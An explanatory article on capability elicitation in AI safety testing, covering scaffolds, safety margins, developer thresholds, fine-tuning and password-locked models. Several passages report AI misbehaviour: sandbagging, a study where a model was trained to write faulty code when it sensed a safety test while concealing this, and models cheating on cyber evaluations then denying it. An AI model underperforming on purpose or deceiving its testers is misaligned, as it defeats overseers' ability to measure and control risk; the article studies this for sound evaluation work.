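# Capability elicitation in practice at AI safety organisations

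## What elicitation is and why safety teams do it

Capability elicitation means working on an AI model after its main training to get its best performance on a given task. AI safety teams use it in testing. Before a developer releases a new language model, its own staff and sometimes outside bodies check whether the model could, for example, help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards. A model may do badly on such a check because it lacks the skill, or because it had a clumsy instruction, no access to a tool it needed, or too little room to work. Through elicitation, testers try to fix these other problems before anyone treats the score as a measure of the model's ability.

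Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. The tester picks a measure of harm, builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier pieces of it, elicits the model's performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from that performance to the harm. Elicitation is the third step, and the extrapolation can be no more reliable than the elicited performance it is based on.

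People disagree about how far elicitation should go. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, call it the art of extracting maximum performance on a task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, is less demanding in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It asks evaluators to bring out a model's abilities to the level that matters for the question at hand, which need not be the maximum. For example, someone who wants to know how a customer-service bot will usually behave has little need to measure its maximum performance.

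Safety testers mostly want to see performance close to the model's best. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, gives the reasons in its elicitation guidelines. Someone who steals the model, or one of the developer's own employees, might modify it to make it more capable. If the developer releases the model to the public, many users will try many approaches, and it is hard to predict what clever prompting will reveal. An outside tester may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Deliberate underperformance, whether by the developer or by the model itself, is called sandbagging, and active elicitation makes it harder to get away with.

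The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). The science is ordinary experimental practice: comparing results against a baseline, running a pilot study, and recording what failed as well as what worked. The craft is knowing how to word a prompt or set up the software around a model, and AISI treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as evolving norms. It also finds that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another, so some of the work probably has to be redone for each new model.

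### The parts of a setup

A household chore shows what elicitors adjust. Suppose someone has a year of bank statements in a folder and wants to know how much the family spent on groceries. A plain chatbot can't answer the question because it has no access to the statements.

The *prompt* is the written instruction. A better prompt explains which shops count, how to treat refunds, and that the answer should be a single number. *Tools* are programs the model can use, in this case one that opens files and one that does arithmetic. The *scaffold*, which many sources call a harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, runs the tools, returns their results, records which months are finished, and repeats the process. A model that works in such a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing, is an *agent*.

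The agent also has a *token budget*, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). If it runs out of tokens while working on August, its total will be wrong even if every earlier step was right. The tester can also allow several attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that gets the figure right 20% of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if the attempts are independent. The extra attempts help the family only if they can tell which of the five totals is correct.

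Unlike the methods so far, *fine-tuning* changes the model itself. It means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case perhaps a few hundred statements with the groceries already marked.

AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Changing the scaffold alone can multiply a score.

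### Score, reachable score and capability

Suppose the plain chatbot gets the grocery total right for none of ten households, and the full agent gets it right for eight. A team that tested only the chatbot would measure a score of zero, though the same model could reach eight, and perhaps nine with a scaffold that nobody has built yet. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a team measured and the score it could have reached with more or better elicitation. Nobody can fully know its size, because the best setup may not exist yet.

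What the model can do at all is a further question, and a partly philosophical one. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) roughly defines a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because it is unclear what trying means for a language model. In practice, testers use elicitation as a substitute for trying. They set up the test so that the model's output is aimed at the task, and hope that a better setup would not have brought out much more.

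Reports of test results often treat the measured score as the model's capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration. On that view, "the model cannot do the accounts" would mean "the model could not do the accounts in a chat window with no files".

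### What a success and a failure prove

If the agent produces the right total without cheating, that setup can do the task, and no later result will change this. A failure shows only that the setup failed on that attempt.

Many failures have mundane causes. METR calls a failed run a *spurious failure* if it has a simple, general fix and gives little evidence about the model's ability. For example, a bug might cut off the end of the task instructions, or the agent might submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. Refusals are also spurious failures, because a model that refuses to attempt a dangerous task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. Testers therefore prefer to use a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing.

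A failure is still some evidence that the model can't do the task, and it is stronger evidence when the team was more likely to find a working setup if one existed. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that some workable setup would let the model do a task. If the team's elicitation would find an existing setup 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the same failure lowers the chance to about 41%. In general, starting from even odds, the chance after a failure is (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), where *e* is the probability of finding a working setup if one exists.

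So nearly everything depends on *e*, and nobody knows how to measure it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend), wrote in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that the field had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities by testing it. Apollo grants in a footnote that absence of evidence is some evidence of absence, but objects to treating it as conclusive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that current tests are insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's own result as a lower bound that a third party with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed.

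Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an *upper* bound on what a model might achieve once deployed. A score alone gives only a lower bound, but it also gives an upper bound on what a particular group could do with the model if the testers are at least as capable as that group. This assumption looks reasonable in Redwood's example, where a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. Redwood doubts that any developer could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps improving its methods after the test ends.

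### Contests, development sets and test sets

A success counts only if evaluators can check that it was achieved by honest means, which helps to explain why so much elicitation research uses capture-the-flag (CTF) contests. These are security competitions, originally for people, in which each challenge hides a unique string of characters called the flag. A contestant can reach the flag only by finding and using a weakness in the system. Petrov and Volkov list cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and web security among the usual subjects. Scoring takes no judgement, because the submitted string either matches the flag or doesn't, and human teams who enter the same contest provide a comparison.

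Even when an agent finds the real flag, the result can mislead if the team tuned the agent on that challenge. Elicitation is trial and error, and after a team has adjusted a prompt fifty times against the same twenty tasks, the prompt will contain advice that helps only with those tasks. Teams therefore split their tasks into a *development set*, which they use to improve the agent, and a *test set*, which they hold back to measure it.

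The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks failure to separate the items used for tuning from those used for the final measurement among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring two to five items by hand, tuning on 70–80% of the items, and keeping 20–30% for the final measurement, which nobody should look at during tuning. These figures are rules of thumb. The absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentage, and a team with thousands of items doesn't need to tune on most of them.

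### Understating and overstating

A test can overstate or understate what a model can do. If it understates, the developer may release the model with safeguards too weak for the danger it poses. This mistake is worse if no one can correct it later. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch how people use it and tighten the controls, but it loses that option once the weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public. METR (2024) assumes that some understatement remains and suggests adding a *safety margin* to the measured score, to allow for capability that later work on the model could unlock.

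A test can overstate a model's capability if the model met the tasks and their solutions in training, if the scoring code accepts a wrong answer, or if the team tuned its agent on the tasks it reports. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up answers online. AISI warns that this can make a model look more capable than it is, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

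An overstated score wastes money and time. Apollo Research pointed out that the security measures a developer must take once a model crosses a danger threshold can delay a release for months, and that the company might lose important investment as a result. Apollo expected developers to challenge the tests in doubtful cases and to go to court in extreme ones. A test that has raised a false alarm would be easy to challenge.

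Safety testers generally consider understating a model's capabilities worse than overstating them, and some of their rules deliberately reflect this. METR wants specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation from an existing solution, before a tester discards a task on which the model did well. A surprisingly high score is not enough. The worry is that a tester who can freely discard successes can lower the total to whatever level is convenient.

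European rules reflect the same preference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

### Who does the work

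Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own testers and use the results in their safety frameworks. The UK government has been building up AISI since November 2023, and the institute has tested several models before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. The centre drew on its evaluations with US developers for the draft guidance that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

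Among the independent organisations, METR focuses on long autonomous tasks and AI research, while Apollo Research focuses on scheming. Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, studies hacking ability among other things. Irregular, a security company, builds and runs cyber tests for developers.

"In-house" can refer to a developer's staff testing their own model, or to the staff of an evaluator such as METR or AISI building their own agents and doing their own elicitation on another organisation's model. In both cases, the result depends on what one organisation's staff thought to try. An outside team is anyone else who works on the same model or tasks, so METR is an in-house team for its own tests and an outside team to OpenAI. Outside teams have more than once got better performance from a model than the first testers did. Petrov and Volkov want to make this routine through *elicitation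 bounties*, prize money for whoever gets the best performance from AI on set tasks.

### The evals gap

Good elicitation needs good tasks, and these are scarce. Apollo Research uses the term "evals gap" for the possibility that rigorous claims about safety will require more and better evaluations than exist. This differs from the elicitation gap, where a team has run a test but the score came out too low. The evals gap is mostly about tests that nobody has written or that aren't good enough to base a decision on, though Apollo counts poor elicitation among its causes.

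Apollo describes existing tests as spot checks of each area of risk. One good suite can take a small research team several months, and running the tests may be only about a tenth of the total effort. Even widely used tests have had basic faults. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from real software projects, included a significant number that were underspecified or impossible to solve, and no amount of elicitation would have helped a model with those.

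That was in November 2024, and the shortage has since become visible at the top of the difficulty scale. In May 2026 AISI found that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow set of cyber tests, even with a capped token budget (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). AISI said that without the cap, success rates would have been too high to calculate its usual estimate reliably. Better elicitation cannot add much to a score already near 100%, so a team in that position needs harder tasks before it needs a better agent.

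## Deciding how much effort the test must match

A team has to name the people it is worried about before it can say how much elicitation is enough, because a score is an upper bound only on what groups no more capable than the testers could do. A usable question might be "Could someone with no security training, a few hundred dollars and a month of free evenings use the released model to break into a small company's network?" rather than "Can this model carry out a cyberattack?" The more specific question defines the attacker's skill, money and time. It also defines their access, because that person gets the model as the developer serves it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, and can't retrain it.

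The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies do what security specialists call threat modelling. They should write down the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, then look for the steps where attackers usually get stuck, since help from a model matters most there.

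The AI Security Institute applies the same thinking to elicitation, distinguishing attackers by their technical ability to use elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford. An attacker may have one of these without the others. For example, a microbiologist who can spot a wrong answer at once may not know how to build an agent.

### A novice, a skilled group and a thief

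| Attacker | What the attacker can change | A test that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chat window | The wording of the questions | People of similar skill use the released product with its safeguards on |
| Skilled group with its own agent | Prompts, tools, scaffold, number of attempts | Specialists build the best agent they can around the model |
| Thief who has the weights | All of that, and the model itself through fine-tuning | Specialists fine-tune the model and build the agent |

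METR's three reasons for testing an improved model apply to different rows of this table. The risk that someone steals the model or an employee modifies it is a reason to fine-tune. If a developer could guarantee that nobody would steal the weights, METR would drop that concern but would still want good prompts and tools for any widely released model. The suspicion that a developer has adjusted its model to fail the test is unrelated to attackers, so it justifies active elicitation even when the likely user is a novice.

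Someone who steals a model could improve it without a developer's budget. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published methods for improving models after their main training. The fine-tuning for these methods typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so those shares would come to less than $500,000 and $5,000 respectively. These figures exclude labour, which they did not estimate.

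Skilled groups probably deserve more attention than they get. The Frontier Model Forum found that companies' cyber thresholds focus on help for low-skilled attackers and generally leave out expert, well-funded ones, who may gain less from a model at first but could do the most harm. Specialists who build their own agent can get a lot out of a model. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals In Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues compared agents with professional security testers on a large organisation's live network, and report that purpose-built agents can outperform 90% of the professionals.

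Testing novices with only a chat window is becoming outdated. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server where an attacker had been running two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave only vague instructions and let the agent fill in the rest. We can't tell from one attacker's logs how common this is, but a team that tests what novices can do in 2026 should probably give them an off-the-shelf agent as well as a chat window.

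### People with chatbots, then agents alone

Two studies by RAND, an American research institute, suggest how much the choice of setup can matter. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the first, a randomised trial commissioned by AISI and run between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave a set of security challenges to 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, and gave half of the participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

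The models did not help much. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges with or without AI, and the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, which suggests, but doesn't establish, a benefit for beginners. Half of the people with AI access also met refusals from the models' safeguards, and 40% of them had to follow up three or more times.

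*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people had failed the harder ones even with eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process hung. RAND published the two reports four weeks apart, in May and June 2026, and someone who read only the first would be much less worried.

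Both the agent setup and the models changed between the two studies, so the setup may not explain the whole difference. To separate the two effects, RAND would need to run the 2025 models inside Claude Code and have people use the 4.6 models through a chat window. If the 2025 models also solved the challenges as agents, the trial missed an ability they already had. If they failed, the newer models would explain most of the improvement. Sperisen and colleagues present their result mainly as a change in what AI could do between 2025 and April 2026, but the two studies don't settle whether that is right.

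The studies also measured different things. The trial measured how many people finished a challenge, while in the retest, researchers who already knew the challenges supervised an agent. The claim that any novice could do the same is therefore an inference, though the simple prompts make it plausible. There was also some contamination, because one model picked up progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money.

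A team worried about attackers who have agents needs to test agents. A trial of people with chatbots is useful for learning what people can do with chatbots, but its result can't replace a test of agents.

### How much extra work can add

METR ran a cleaner comparison in March 2024, changing the model and the scaffold in separate steps. It built a series of agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them 195 moderately easy tasks from 12 families, including programming, repairing servers, answering difficult questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

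METR started with the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, in a simple agent that could run commands and Python code. This agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points). With OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same agent succeeded on 30% (plus or minus 6). METR puts the gain from OpenAI's later training at 26 percentage points rather than 25, presumably because of rounding. METR's best agent gained about as much from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

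METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and it trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose 8 points to 38% (plus or minus 6), but the gain was not statistically significant, despite what METR calls nontrivial effort. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model, so testing with a poor scaffold can substantially understate what a model can do.

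METR concluded that a team should make sure a model has been trained to follow instructions and do basic agent work before evaluating it. More tentatively, it thought that dramatic further gains would be hard to get once a developer has done this training competently.

Both numbers are uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26 points may be too high. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out several obvious techniques, so the 8 points may be too low. The tasks also didn't test dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have trained its models less on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, which would leave outsiders more room to improve performance on the dangerous ones.

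I would be wary of carrying either figure over to a 2026 model.

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. But *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance kept rising with more computing power per attempt. Davidson and colleagues also note that larger models often gain more from these enhancements than smaller ones. But products such as Claude Code already come with a scaffold built by the developer, so some of what METR added by hand in 2024 may now be standard. The remaining gap could be larger or smaller than 8 points, and measuring it would require a new experiment on the model in question.

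### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight points on METR's tasks can't be compared with eight points on a chemistry exam. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by converting improvements into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p*, and an enhancement raises its score to *p\**. Let *C′* be the compute that a model of the same family would need to score *p\** without the enhancement. The *compute-equivalent gain* is *C′*/*C*.

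One of their examples uses PaLM, a family of Google models. The versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) trained on the same 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model took about 9 times as much (540/62). Chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model a few worked solutions so that it reasons step by step, improved the smaller model's results on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by more than switching to the larger model did. The gain, measured in training compute, is therefore at least about 9 times. The method needs no training, though each answer can take up to ten times as much compute to produce.

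That figure is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it was easy to catch up with. The gains were smaller when Davidson and colleagues looked at more recent models. Gains also vary by task. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but no significant gain in translation, even though a translator was among its tools.

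Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some above 20. The survey relied on other people's published results and doesn't claim high confidence in any single estimate. It also suggests that returns may diminish when a team combines several enhancements for the same task, in which case multiplying the separate gains would exaggerate the total.

Compute-equivalent gain often can't be calculated for agents. A bare language model can't browse the web or run a program however much compute went into it, so there is no *C′* to find. This is a problem for safety testers, who often want to measure agents most. The measure is still useful as a rough warning. METR's example protocol suggests that a developer check its test results before building a version with, say, four times the effective compute. An enhancement with a gain of 5 could improve performance on some tasks by a similar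 amount without any large training run.

### Adding a safety margin

METR's protocol adds a safety margin to the measured score before comparing the result with a danger threshold. The margin should cover whatever could plausibly happen to the model after the decision, such as several more months of elicitation or, for a model with public weights, fine-tuning by outsiders.

The choice of margin can easily decide whether a model passes. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can do 50% of a set of tasks, and the measured score is 30%. Adding METR's 8 points as a margin gives 38%, so the model passes. Adding the 26 points gives 56%, so it needs the stronger safeguards. The smaller margin would suit a model that already has good instruction training and a reasonable agent, and the larger one a model that has had neither. Both margins are crude, because a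 gain measured on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

A developer can also build the margin into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A 10% pass mark is lower than most products would need, which leaves room for someone to improve on the model's measured performance.

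Davidson and colleagues think a smaller margin may be enough if the developer can detect and stop risky uses, which it can't do with stolen or openly released weights. Eli and Joel, writing for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, tried to estimate how quickly such enhancements improve, but got only very rough figures and concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments. A developer releasing weights therefore needs a margin that covers years of other people's work, but has little evidence for calculating it.

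In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to take responsibility for their choice by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to making the choice of attacker a legal matter, because it requires elicitation to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Signing the Code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks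 and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

The companies' thresholds also imply how much elicitation is needed, since a threshold often describes a user or a setup. The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds in force in January 2026. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes a model with tools that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, so a test for it needs a strong agent. Amazon refers to a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject. Microsoft's highest level covers both a low-skilled attacker and a well-resourced expert, so it needs two different tests. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks but doesn't say for whom, so its testers have to decide that.

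Several of these frameworks have changed since. Anthropic issued version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in April 2026. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request an external review of its risk reports, and the reviewer might well ask whether the testers tried hard enough. Google DeepMind (2025) added a category called Tracked Capability Levels to its framework in the same month. OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and the Californian law.

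The companies tend to express safety margins in words. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Google DeepMind says it applies safeguards before a model reaches its critical levels. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Acting on "cannot rule out" is cautious because the company doesn't wait for a test to prove the danger. But an outsider can't tell from any of these phrases how large the margin is.

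A December 2025 audit by Stelling and colleagues suggests that this vagueness is widespread. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% in the part that includes how companies monitor their models and compare the results with their thresholds. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in that part would have scored 54%.

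The scores depend partly on how demanding the criteria are, and the auditors grant that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies' testers do. A developer could elicit thoroughly and still score badly because its framework doesn't commit it to doing so. Outsiders can't easily tell such a developer from one that did the minimum. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the companies, acknowledges that developers' elicitation methods are not standardised, which makes their cyber results hard to compare.

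## Preparing the model: version, access, fine-tuning and hidden ability

Once a team has decided whose abilities to match, it needs a version of the model to test. Developers usually have several, because training produces a series of snapshots, called checkpoints. Customers use a late checkpoint that has gone through safety training and often runs behind separate filters. The same tasks can give a different score on each version.

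### Choosing a version

Testing an early snapshot leaves more time, but the score will miss any ability the model gains in later training. OpenAI accepted a small risk of this in 2025 when it tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checkpoint's abilities were similar to those of the finished model. A snapshot can also have had too little training to be tested well, as METR found when it tested GPT-4 before and after OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. A team that has to start early can rerun some tasks on the release version to see whether the score has changed.

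The next choice is whether to use a helpful-only model. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a version not to refuse and to do better at biology, which scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Some of the gain came from the biology training rather than from removing refusals.

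Refusals matter less in other subjects. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss never refused, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model used for comparison, refused only 0.7% of the time, so OpenAI tested the ordinary version of o3 rather than a helpful-only one. Training away refusals can also make a model less capable, in which case tests of the helpful-only version would understate the original model's ability. Wallace and colleagues found that, with some tuning, gpt-oss could refuse almost nothing and still keep its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

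Even a helpful-only model can score zero if the developer leaves its deployment filters on. These separate programs check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. One blocked step can end an agent's run, and the result may look like a failure by the model. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations to AI developers, suggests giving outside evaluators at least a helpful-only model without such filters. Filters should stay on only in a test of what a novice could do with the released product.

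Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but testers cannot always see this reasoning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained a model to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw signs of a safety test. The model discussed underperforming in its private reasoning, while its code and explanation looked innocent. It would have seemed bad at programming to a tester who could not see the reasoning.

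Visible reasoning matters less for detecting deliberate underperformance than this example suggests. A second model that read only the final answers could still distinguish the model that was underperforming on purpose from models that were actually weak. A developer can also train a model to underperform without reasoning about it, so the absence of such reasoning doesn't prove that the model performed at its full ability.

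### What a developer has and an evaluator may lack

A developer's own testers can choose among all these versions and train new ones. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used the same training system as for its reasoning models and assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. An outside evaluator gets only what the developer agrees to share, such as the public fine-tuning service that METR had to use for GPT-4. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* treats good fine-tuning access as a bonus, even though fine-tuning can uncover a lot.

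One compromise is for the developer to do the training and outsiders to supply the tests. OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, to run four of SecureBio's tests on gpt-oss before and after the biology training. This keeps the dangerous version of the model inside the company, but the outsiders have to rely on the developer to train the model well, and a half-hearted effort would be hard to spot from the scores.

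An evaluator who has a model's weights but no permission to train it can still examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for signs of hidden ability. AISI's testers tried this in 2025, with mixed results discussed below.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose a model can't total a family's grocery spending from bank statements until it is fine-tuned on three worked examples. It could probably add all along and had misunderstood the task. If it needed 50,000 examples, it may have learned something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call the first case elicitation and the second teaching. Both models might have had the same score before fine-tuning, so the starting score can't distinguish the two cases.

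The difference matters for safety because it affects who could use the ability. Someone with little money and data may be able to bring out an ability the model already has. If the ability is absent, an attacker has to supply more information, and Donoway and colleagues argue that this barrier is higher and more predictable.

Their proposed measure, *excess description length* (EDL), counts how much useful information the model takes from its training examples. It relies on the idea that a correct answer costs few bits to write down if the model already expected it, and many if the answer came as a surprise. If the model gave the correct answer a probability *p*, the cost is −log₂ *p* bits. Let ℓᵢ be the cost of the *i*-th answer just before the model trains on it, *n* the number of examples, and *L* the average cost of a fresh answer once training is over. Then

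EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*.

Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, so at first each answer takes 1 bit to encode. One example is enough to show the first model what the questions are about, and every later answer takes only 0.1 bits, so its EDL is 0.9 bits. The second model improves steadily and reaches 0.1 bits only at the end. Its answers average about 0.55 bits, which is 0.45 bits above the final level, so its EDL over the 1,000 questions is about 450 bits. Both models finish with the same score, but the second had to learn about 500 times as much from the examples.

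*Bits That Count* tests the measure on several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training may change, rather than the number of examples. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions.

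Fine-tuning can also be used to test for hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains random fractions of a model's parameters on a behaviour and records how close each fraction comes to the result of training all the parameters. It then compares the suspect model with control models of similar size. If the suspect model learns the behaviour with unusually few parameters, it may already have had the behaviour. But the testers need control models that they believe don't have the hidden behaviour.

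In practice, it is often hard to tell whether training has revealed an ability or created one. Early in training, a model may be learning the answer format, which looks like rapid progress but isn't a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't settle the question, because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each reveal abilities or create them. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on examples of good answers, and very good examples can pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced. *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own attempts and strengthens whatever earns a reward, which may only make existing behaviour more common.

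Whether a safety claim must cover only the abilities a model already has, or also those it could be taught, depends on who can train the model. If a developer keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, customers can't use an ability that testers had to teach the model, but a clever prompt might bring out one that testers only revealed. Once the weights are public, attackers can also teach the model new abilities, so the claim also depends on how much that would cost them. If a small fine-tuning run fails to raise the score, that is decent evidence that the model has no hidden ability, but weak evidence about what someone with a large training budget could add.

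### Password-locked models

To find out how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. Natural examples are rare, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. An ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that works. To create such hidden abilities, the researchers trained each model to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. They could then try to recover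 the ability without the password, using the score with the password as the ceiling.

The main experiments covered four tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), competition mathematics (12,500), explaining what is wrong with a piece of code (3,726), and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge (15,439). The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers set aside 30% of the problems for recovery attempts and another 20% to measure the result.

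**Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best.** On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples weren't much better than 4. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. This fits the later work on EDL, since a choice among four letters can carry at most 2 bits.

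Training on examples from only one branch of mathematics, or of only one difficulty, also recovered the model's performance on the others. This worked even between subjects that the researchers had locked with different passwords, though the results varied by subject on MMLU. This helps a safety team that can write demonstrations for only some of the tasks it cares about.

Poor demonstrations limited the models' performance, even when there were more of them. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed well below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 dangerous-ability tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem could occur with a model better than all available demonstrators.

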